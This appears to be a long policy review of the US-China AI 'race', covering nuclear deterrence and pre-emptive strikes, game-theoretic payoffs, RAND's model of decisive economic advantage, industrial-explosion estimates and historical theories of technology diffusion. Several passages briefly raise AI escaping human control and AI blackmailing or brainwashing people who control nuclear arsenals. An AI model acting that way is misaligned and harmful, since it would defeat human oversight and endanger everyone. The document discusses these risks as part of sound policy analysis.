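Arbel and Tokson accept that a self-improving AI could in principle open such a gap, but they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. A runaway lead would disprove their claim that AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities. Even then, they say, the contest would go on unless the winner used its temporary advantage to cripple its rival permanently. They think politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean this. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's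 *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, also doubts that America would keep superintelligence to itself unless its advantage was decisive immediately. Like Graylin, he cites the atomic bomb.

### Nuclear weapons and pre-emptive attack

America cannot safely dominate a country that can still destroy American cities, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on its fourth step. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could remove that threat. He gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

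An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and because nobody could rehearse the whole operation, Fearon does not see how even an AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, because a rival could smuggle small warheads into the country as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on underwater drones.

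Unlike objections that depend on AI progress slowing down, Fearon's also applies to superintelligence, but it has gaps. The delays that slow an attacker's new weapons also slow a defender's countermeasures, so a country that waited for its rival's breakthrough before starting to hide its warheads might be too late. Fearon also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a nuclear arsenal. And deterrence protects a country's survival much better than its other interests, so the leading country in AI could gain a lot of power without disarming anyone. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or hold less vital territory, and that better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

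Aschenbrenner's argument also works only if the rival waits while the leader pulls away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that the belief need not be true. Americans who argue persuasively that superintelligence means domination therefore give China more reason to attack before the United States builds it.

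Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, worries more about a slow race than a fast one. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate in the period before AGI, when they cannot tell what their rivals have. A fast race would shorten that period if it were open enough for governments to follow each other's progress, but countries racing for a decisive weapon have good reason to hide theirs. Kreps also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway.

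### Why should models outweigh factories?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States must keep pace with China. But he calls Amodei's reasoning incomplete because it moves from a better model to military domination without explaining the steps between. Drones require minerals, components, energy, factories, engineers and trained units. He asks why model capability should be decisive and manufacturing, energy and engineering talent secondary.

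Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence, once built, would supply the rest by doing the engineers' work and running the robots that build the factories. But he also says that industrial mobilisation will be the main constraint on the largest training clusters. The very largest would need 100 gigawatts of power, and he thinks China is better than America at building things. So even in his account, a country needs an industrial base to reach superintelligence.

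Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to overcome all these constraints, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate, with AGI as the prize
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to spread AI through the economy while managing the disruption
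- to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use
- to the bottom on safety, a race that both countries should avoid

They think the United States leads narrowly in the first and is in a far more precarious position in the others. China already runs "dark factories" without human workers. It can also turn commercial technology into military capability faster, because the state requires companies to cooperate with the armed forces. In his later essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl expects each country to lead in some contests, so that neither can dominate.

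This describes 2026 well, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner, who thinks whoever wins the first race will quickly win the next three. Kahl's conclusion holds only if the races stay separate. They have so far, though no country has yet had an AI that could run the other races for it.

### Whether racing pays

Even if superintelligence would bring domination, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, racing to it would be against a country's own interests. They identify four assumptions behind racing: that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it alone gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or will. They then score the outcomes for two countries, using the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

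| Outcome | Racers' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the racers' view, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In that column, racing and restraint tie at 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 to restraint's 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, unless a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

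Suppose that if a country races, its rival is certain to race too, so the country can expect a score of 1. If it holds back, it can expect 3 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the rival races anyway. Holding back is then the better choice whenever *p* is below two-thirds. With the racers' own scores, it is better only when *p* is below one-third. These thresholds take the scores more literally than intended, but they show how much the result depends on the fourth assumption.

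Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that no rival is certain to race, and the lack of a Chinese crash programme for AGI supports this claim for now. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers of a race. The first is that the United States might provoke China into trying much harder, and then lose. The second is war. They doubt that either country would deliberately attack a nuclear-armed rival over something its leaders still regard as science fiction, but a visible intelligence explosion could change that, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan. The third, which past arms races did not have, is loss of control. Racing leaves less time and money for making sure that AI does what people intend, and no country would win if a superintelligence escaped human control.

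### The racers' best replies

A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if an American lead would never be decisive. The United States may be unable to disarm China and still worry about Chinese AI breaking into its weapons systems or helping to take Taiwan. Fearon allows that a country's conventional forces could become much stronger for a time if it alone could disable the other side's military communications and find every intrusion into its own. This argument withstands most of the objections to Aschenbrenner, but it justifies less than he wants. It is a good reason to keep up, especially in defences, but a poor reason to put maximising the lead above everything else, because if a few months' lead is too short for America to dominate China, it is also too short for the reverse.

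The other reply is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its compute to safety research. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons. A country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". The current American lead is much closer to two months than to two years.

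Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan also works only if China does not attack during the wait or refuse the terms, and if Washington wants to use its lead to work on safety. The last condition may not hold. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has argued that adopting military AI too slowly is more dangerous than using systems whose goals do not fully match people's. American companies also compete with one another, and Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

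### Winning and slowing down

Amodei wants both to stay ahead of China and to slow down, and the two goals are compatible in principle. If democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, chip controls that lengthen the lead also give them more time for safety. But nobody knows how much time they have, because nearly all published estimates of the lead are backward-looking. The controls also antagonise China, whose cooperation would allow a longer slowdown. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script.

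Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed that essay, but critics attacked it for opposing reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had said that whoever wins AI wins. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

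Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the September essay by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the state that owns it. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run that risk too. But Amodei also credits American companies there with "carefully preventing" it, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that prevention is falling behind.

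The November plan also drew criticism from both sides. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Mowshowitz complained that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that short takes almost nothing from the United States' lead and adds almost no time for safety work. For a delay to be useful, the other American laboratories would have to join in, and if it were longer than the American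 lead, China would have to join too.

### What argument alone cannot settle

Nobody can deduce how much automated research would speed up military technology. If it doubled the pace, a six-month lead would equal one year of progress at the current pace. If it multiplied the pace by 50, the same lead would equal 25 years, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq. Reasonable people hold views across that range, and their conclusions about racing depend largely on the number they assume. It is also impossible to deduce how quickly a country could turn new designs into weapons, or whether its rival could protect a nuclear arsenal in that time.

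China's response is even harder to predict, because it depends partly on what the United States does. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. If the United States races because it expects China to, China may start racing for the same reason.

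## Economic models: when an early AI lead lasts and when it fades

Racers and critics disagree about whether a lead in AI would grow or shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy in a world where AI can do any job a person can. The report uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a self-reinforcing economic lead that widens until rivals cannot catch up. The term covers only income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a country that became vastly richer could also dominate others politically or militarily.

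### How a lead can feed on itself

Sytsma tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology (Δx): how much better the leader's AI is
- deployment (Δz): how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI
- hardware (Δh): how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including data centres, chips and energy
- capital (Δκ): how many more ordinary machines and buildings the leader has per person

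The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 a hundred times as much. Separating technology from deployment allows for political scientist Jeffrey Ding's view that countries gain power mainly by adopting a technology widely, whoever invents it.

The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

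- change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)
- change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any amount by which Δz exceeds Δh)
- change in Δh = μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Here Δy is the income gap, 0.3 × Δκ + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz), with Δh replacing Δz when hardware is short.

Three of the parameters create feedback. β measures how much AI improves from the data and experience that use produces, ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The λ terms are usually negative, because imitation, saturated markets or rivals' investment narrow the leader's advantage. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. But λx can be positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI.

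Capital mostly affects timing, so slow investment delays a widening income gap but cannot stop it. If investors respond slowly, a lead in productivity has 70% of its eventual effect on income at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds more machines and buildings.

### When the gap widens without an intelligence explosion

Even if λx is negative, so that imitation erodes the technology lead, the overall gap can still widen. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

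βρ > λx × λz.

In words, the loop from better AI to wider use and back to better AI is stronger than the forces that erode the leads in technology and deployment. When hardware is scarce, the condition is

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

Now income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the AI. For the lead to last, this loop must be stronger than the erosion of the technology and hardware leads, after allowing for the hardware that the leader's extra income buys.

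Sytsma gives illustrative values for several scenarios. In each of the three below, λx, λz and λh are equal.

| Scenario | Each λ | β | ρ | μ | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 < 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225: widens | 0.01 < 0.015: closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04: widens | 0.09 > 0.02: widens |

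In the scaling wall scenario, AI progress slows and rivals copy quickly, so the gap halves every three or four years. The development flywheel widens the gap in both cases, even though rivals imitate fairly quickly, because AI improves so much with use.

The stable gap depends on hardware being scarce, and even then it is closing, with a half-life of about 32 years. If the leader had plenty of hardware, its lead would widen under the same parameter values.

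Hardware counts as scarce here when the leader's advantage in deploying AI exceeds its advantage in hardware. The United States has about seven times China's compute, so the first condition is the relevant one unless the US advantage in deployment is even larger. Whether that condition holds depends on β and ρ, which nobody has measured for AGI.

### What the simulations found

Because many of the values are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Depending on the combination, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the gap tended to close. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's by year 20, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The gap also widened in the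 remaining runs, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but did not make convergence rarer. With fast capital, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a 24-month one. About a fifth of runs converged in each case.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs had a positive λx, which means AI progress feeds on itself. When λx is positive, the right-hand side of both conditions is zero or negative, so the lead always widens. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had this feedback. If he had drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of all runs would have included it.

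Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, only 82 (5%) did, and more than half converged. So an early lead usually becomes enormous if AI progress feeds on itself, and otherwise it usually fades or stays modest. The simulations cannot show which case applies in reality.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also debatable. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, and supposed that automating research would make this four times faster. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation:

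0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

But this adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that, a λx of 0.50 makes the gap grow faster than the estimate supports.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing, supplies and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

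Without self-reinforcing AI progress, the weak version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 30% of cases, the medium version in 68% and the strong version in 93%. Containment prevented one in only 10% to 19%. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

With self-reinforcing progress, even strong denial prevented the gap in only 12% of cases and delayed it by a little over a year in the rest. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, which makes little difference if λx is 0.3. Strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted much earlier. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Without an intelligence explosion, however, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of starting points.

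These policies are for the country that is behind, so they are poor evidence about American chip controls, which the leader uses to hold back the follower. They are more relevant to what China could do to the United States by withholding things that American AI companies need.

### Trade and other omissions

The two economies in the model do not trade goods or services. Trade could narrow the gap, since a follower that buys AI services gets some of the benefit without inventing anything. But it does not guarantee convergence. In *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy*, Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu (2024) built a two-country model in which, if one country grows forever by automating every task, the other cannot.

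Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that it does what its operators want, and that an economy makes a single product. The single-product assumption leaves out one of the critics' main points, because a country with excellent software and few machine tools looks the same in the model as one with poor software and many machine tools.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

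Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research group Forethought, uses a simpler argument. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, he asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson expects growth to accelerate as a result, and illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

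Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and grows at 3% a year, while the smaller one grows at 1.5%. If both rates stayed fixed, the ratio of their outputs would rise to 2.7 after 20 years. Under the hyperbolic equation, it would reach 3.5 after 20 years and 11 after 30. After 33 years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit.

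But if countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% of world output because of its lead in AI. He compares it with Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%. The analogy is weak because Britain took four centuries and never came close to half. His argument about alliances is stronger, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output, though an alliance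 would pass 50% only if all of them joined.

Cutting off trade would reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover, and it could also cut off trade gradually.

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously as an objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, for example by distilling its models or taking its robots apart. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, which is good for each company but helps other countries catch up. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls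 against authoritarian countries.

### Why the factories might be somewhere else

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AGI. AI's thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany, so the pattern would continue.

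Leading in AI may not be enough to restore American industry. One of the main proponents of the idea that a country could use AI to dominate the world economy thinks that, without deliberate intervention, most of the new factories will be built abroad. American companies might still collect much of the profit, particularly if one of them had a monopoly on AI. But if several competed to sell AI to German manufacturers, the manufacturers could keep most of the gains. Germany could tax the production in either case. In a war, a factory in the United States is also worth more to the country than a share of the profits from one abroad.

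Commenters on the essay mainly replied that diffusion would slow sharply relative to the leader's progress. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that people hold now.

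Davidson answered that copying should speed up about as much as inventing if followers also have good AI. He expects they will, because American companies would sell it to them or rivals would develop their own. So the disagreement is mainly about whether followers would have comparable AI during the months that matter. The commenters' argument is stronger if laboratories keep their best models for themselves, and Davidson's is stronger if they sell them widely, which would also earn the leader more in the short run.

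### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and factories, to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can copy a trained model millions of times at once but needs years to make millions of robots. It describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better management, more productive workers and office staff moving into manual jobs.
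2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling in number roughly every year at first.
3. Very small machines build almost anything, and could double in days or weeks.

The third stage is very speculative. The estimate for the second has more evidence behind it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated it from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Together with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, the tables determine the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In an economy with a single product, the calculation would be

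growth rate = yearly output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out each year.

In an economy with hundreds of industries, the answer also depends on their mix. The fastest-growing mix has far more machinery and metal production than today's American economy.

Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, using 2017 production methods and no new technology. Binder's technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling in about ten and a half months, when factories run as intensively as in a national emergency. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories are of little use without new workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

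The result does not depend much on cheap robots. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy would double in just over two years at today's operating hours. Energy matters more, because cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

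But these rates are for an economy already organised for growth. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation, for example, would double in about four years and again in another two. A commenter on the technical version argued that advanced chips could delay the whole expansion because their production takes so long to scale. Binder doubted this but had not studied it in detail. A forum post introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

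### Losing the race to AGI and winning the next one

The first country to get AGI may not come out ahead in an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) provides a way to work out what a head start is worth. He imagines a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a steady flow of goods from the ordinary economy. If that flow is I a year and the sector grows at rate g, its capital after t years is

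K(t) = (I / g) × (eᵍᵗ − 1).

A country that puts in twice as much each year therefore has twice as much automated capital at every point. If two countries have the same growth rate and one starts L years earlier, its advantage eventually settles at

(its flow ÷ the other country's flow) × eᵍᴸ.

With yearly doubling, a six-month lead multiplies the leader's position by 1.41. China could therefore overcome a six-month American lead by putting more than 1.41 times as much machinery, material and construction into robot factories as the United States. Overcoming a two-year lead would take more than four times as much, which would be much harder. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Binder guesses that China's automated economy would grow somewhat faster than America's, although he could not find reliable Chinese data. If so, China would eventually overtake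 the United States regardless of the size of the American head start.

This is one of the few arguments for the importance of factories that gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, because it assumes that AI can run an entire economy. It holds only if China gets AGI of its own, or access to someone else's, soon after the United States does, and if American AI hasn't found a much faster way to build factories in the meantime. The United States could also rely on its allies' factories, but the winner would then be an alliance with most of its industry outside America.

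### Economists who expect bottlenecks

Most economists expect much less than this, typically predicting that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes they may be right. He therefore sees the dispute as more about technology than economics.

The economists Jones and Tonetti offer a reason why growth could be slower even with a great deal of automation. They measured how much automation has contributed to American growth over the past 70 years and used the results to simulate the effects of AI. In their model every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, a factory with unlimited design work but no electricians can produce only as much as its wiring allows.

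Binder agrees that remaining human tasks would limit growth but thinks the limit would be high. If an economy needs tasks in fixed proportions and people must still do a share s of them, workers can move from the automated tasks to the others, and output can grow by a factor of

1 / s

before workers run out. If people still do one task in 20, output can grow twentyfold, which takes a little over four years at one doubling a year. By then, he expects, AI will probably be able to do the rest. If people still do one task in five, output can grow only fivefold. Both sides accept that weak links matter, and disagree about how many will remain and for how long.

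The same question affects the RAND model. In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI be an imperfect substitute for people. If A is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, a 1% increase in AI labour raises the economy's effective labour by

Aᵋ / (1 + Aᵋ) per cent, where ε = (σ − 1) / σ,

and σ measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. Suppose AI does 100 times as much work as people. If σ is 2, another 1% of AI adds 0.91%, and the results are close to those for perfect substitution. If σ is 0.5, which means that people do work AI cannot replace, another 1% of AI adds only 0.01%. Sytsma discusses only values above 1, so his conclusion that AI's growing role strengthens the feedback does not cover an economy with weak links.

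### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Both the RAND simulations and the commenters' reply to Davidson depend on AI speeding up its own development. The best direct evidence of this comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of AI agents in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Jungco (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI published its account of this acceleration, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down.

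These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much they speed up research. Jungco also reports that OpenAI's agents can complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced person several days, but this doesn't show how often they succeed or how much of the company's research consists of such tasks.

The formula for weak links shows roughly how the agents' share of the work affects research speed. If agents did half of all research work instantly, people would have only the other half left, and research would go 1 / 0.5 = 2 times as fast. To reach the fourfold speed-up behind Sytsma's upper limit, agents would have to do 75% of the work. These estimates could be too low, because agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or too high, because some research needs scarce compute or depends on someone choosing the right question.

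Such heavy use of agents suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but usage figures don't measure by how much. λx also concerns the gap between two countries, and Chinese laboratories use agents too. If they gain as much from agents as OpenAI does, research accelerates in both countries and λx stays near or below zero. It becomes positive only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's, because the leader has better agents or more compute to run them on.

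So far the American lead, measured in months, has not obviously grown. This is weaker evidence against feedback than it seems, because the RAND model tracks the gap in capability, and the same lead in months means a larger capability gap when AI improves faster. If AI began to improve twice as fast in both countries and China stayed seven months behind, the capability gap would double.

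## Historical studies: did inventing a technology first make countries powerful?

Economic models can separate the advantage of inventing a technology from that of spreading it, but they cannot show which has mattered more in practice. Political scientists have long debated this question, mostly by looking at three periods: Britain's Industrial Revolution, the age of electricity and chemicals before the First World War, and the spread of computers in the late twentieth century.

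### Two theories of technological power

According to leading-sector theory, a country pulls ahead by being first to master a new, fast-growing industry, then uses the profits to build military and political power. The usual examples are British cotton, German chemicals and Japanese electronics. Wellisz (2024), reviewing a book on the subject for the International Monetary Fund, credits historians such as Paul Kennedy, author of *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, with popularising the theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Anyone who expects the country with the best AI models to dominate is making a similar argument.

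The book Wellisz reviewed, Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that power follows the spread of general-purpose technologies through an economy, regardless of where they were invented. In ECIPE's podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), Ding lists four differences between the theories.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
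|---|---|---|
| When the technology matters | Almost at once | After decades |
| What gives a country its advantage | Innovating first | Adopting most widely |
| Where growth appears | One or two industries | Most of the economy |
| What a country needs | Top scientists and well-kept secrets | Many competent engineers |

The last of these needs is what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the schools, courses and professional bodies that train ordinary engineers. A few brilliant people can invent a machine, but adapting it to breweries, mines and printing works takes thousands of competent engineers. Skill infrastructure eases the shortage of these engineers and gives them a common body of knowledge, so that the industry that makes a technology and the industries that use it can learn from each other.

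Ding's theory is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, and measures success by productivity. He does not try to explain everything that made Britain a great power. For the step from economic to military strength, he relies on Kennedy and other historians, who found that countries gained economic leadership first and military influence later.

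### Britain and cheap iron

If leading-sector theory is right about Britain, growth should have come soon after the great inventions and mostly in cotton textiles. Diffusion theory predicts slower growth across many industries as they adopted iron machinery.

Ding's main evidence is Henry Cort's puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he points out that iron goods were never a large share of British exports and brought no great monopoly profits. The process began to affect growth only around 1815, about 30 years after its invention, when it had led to precision machining and the wider use of iron machines.

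Ding argues that Britain's advantage over France and the Netherlands was a higher average level of technical literacy. British mechanics learned applied mechanics at evening lectures and in mechanics' institutes, not at universities. Other scholars point to Britain's plentiful, easily reached coal. Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery began to spread, yet used the machinery less. This weakens the coal explanation but doesn't rule it out, since decades of cheap coal may be why Britain had so many people who understood iron and engines.

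Britain is a weak test because both theories predict its rise. It led in cotton and in machinery, and Cort was British. Researchers can distinguish between the theories only by the timing and breadth of growth, and economic historians still disagree about how broad British growth was.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

The next case is a better test because the theories predict different winners. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and the world market for synthetic dyes. Some of the best American students went to German universities for doctorates in chemistry. Leading-sector theory therefore predicts that Germany would come out ahead. But the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it), and Germany never did.

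Ding attributes the American lead mainly to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and also built sophisticated machine tools, but American companies used such tools in more industries, to make interchangeable parts. Similarly, MIT and other American schools taught chemical engineering as a set of general processes, such as crystallisation, which companies applied to petroleum and food preservation as well as dyes.

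The Morrill Act of 1862, which funded colleges to teach agriculture and the "mechanical arts", was the main source of American skill infrastructure. By Ding's count, the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many trained engineers. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them mostly theory and gave them few links to industry.

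Even in the United States, the benefits of electricity took about four decades to show up in productivity figures. Factories had used shafts and belts to run all their machines from one steam engine. At first they only replaced the engine with several electric motors, each driving a group of machines. Electricity transformed production once factories gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit.

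However, power differs from productivity, and German chemistry did bring military strength. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008) describes how the chemical company BASF began making synthetic ammonia in 1913 and, during the First World War, turned it into nitrate, a main ingredient of explosives. A related process made petrol from coal, and by 1944 Germany was producing about three million tons of synthetic fuel a year. The fuel needed subsidies and could never compete on world markets, but it kept the German air force flying. A lead in a single industry thus helped Germany fight two world wars, though Germany lost both to alliances with larger economies.

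### The United States and Japan

In the 1980s many prominent Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, because its companies led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Leading-sector theory supported that expectation, but Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

Ding's most telling evidence is that Japan's total factor productivity grew about as fast as America's in industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in industries that used it intensively (*CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, China Leadership Monitor). Ding attributes much of the difference to skill infrastructure, which by then consisted mainly of university degrees in computer science.

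David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, makes the strongest challenge to this account in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. Kang argues that Japan had far too few people to match the American economy, and that its politicians refused to make necessary reforms. He calculates that Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per person.

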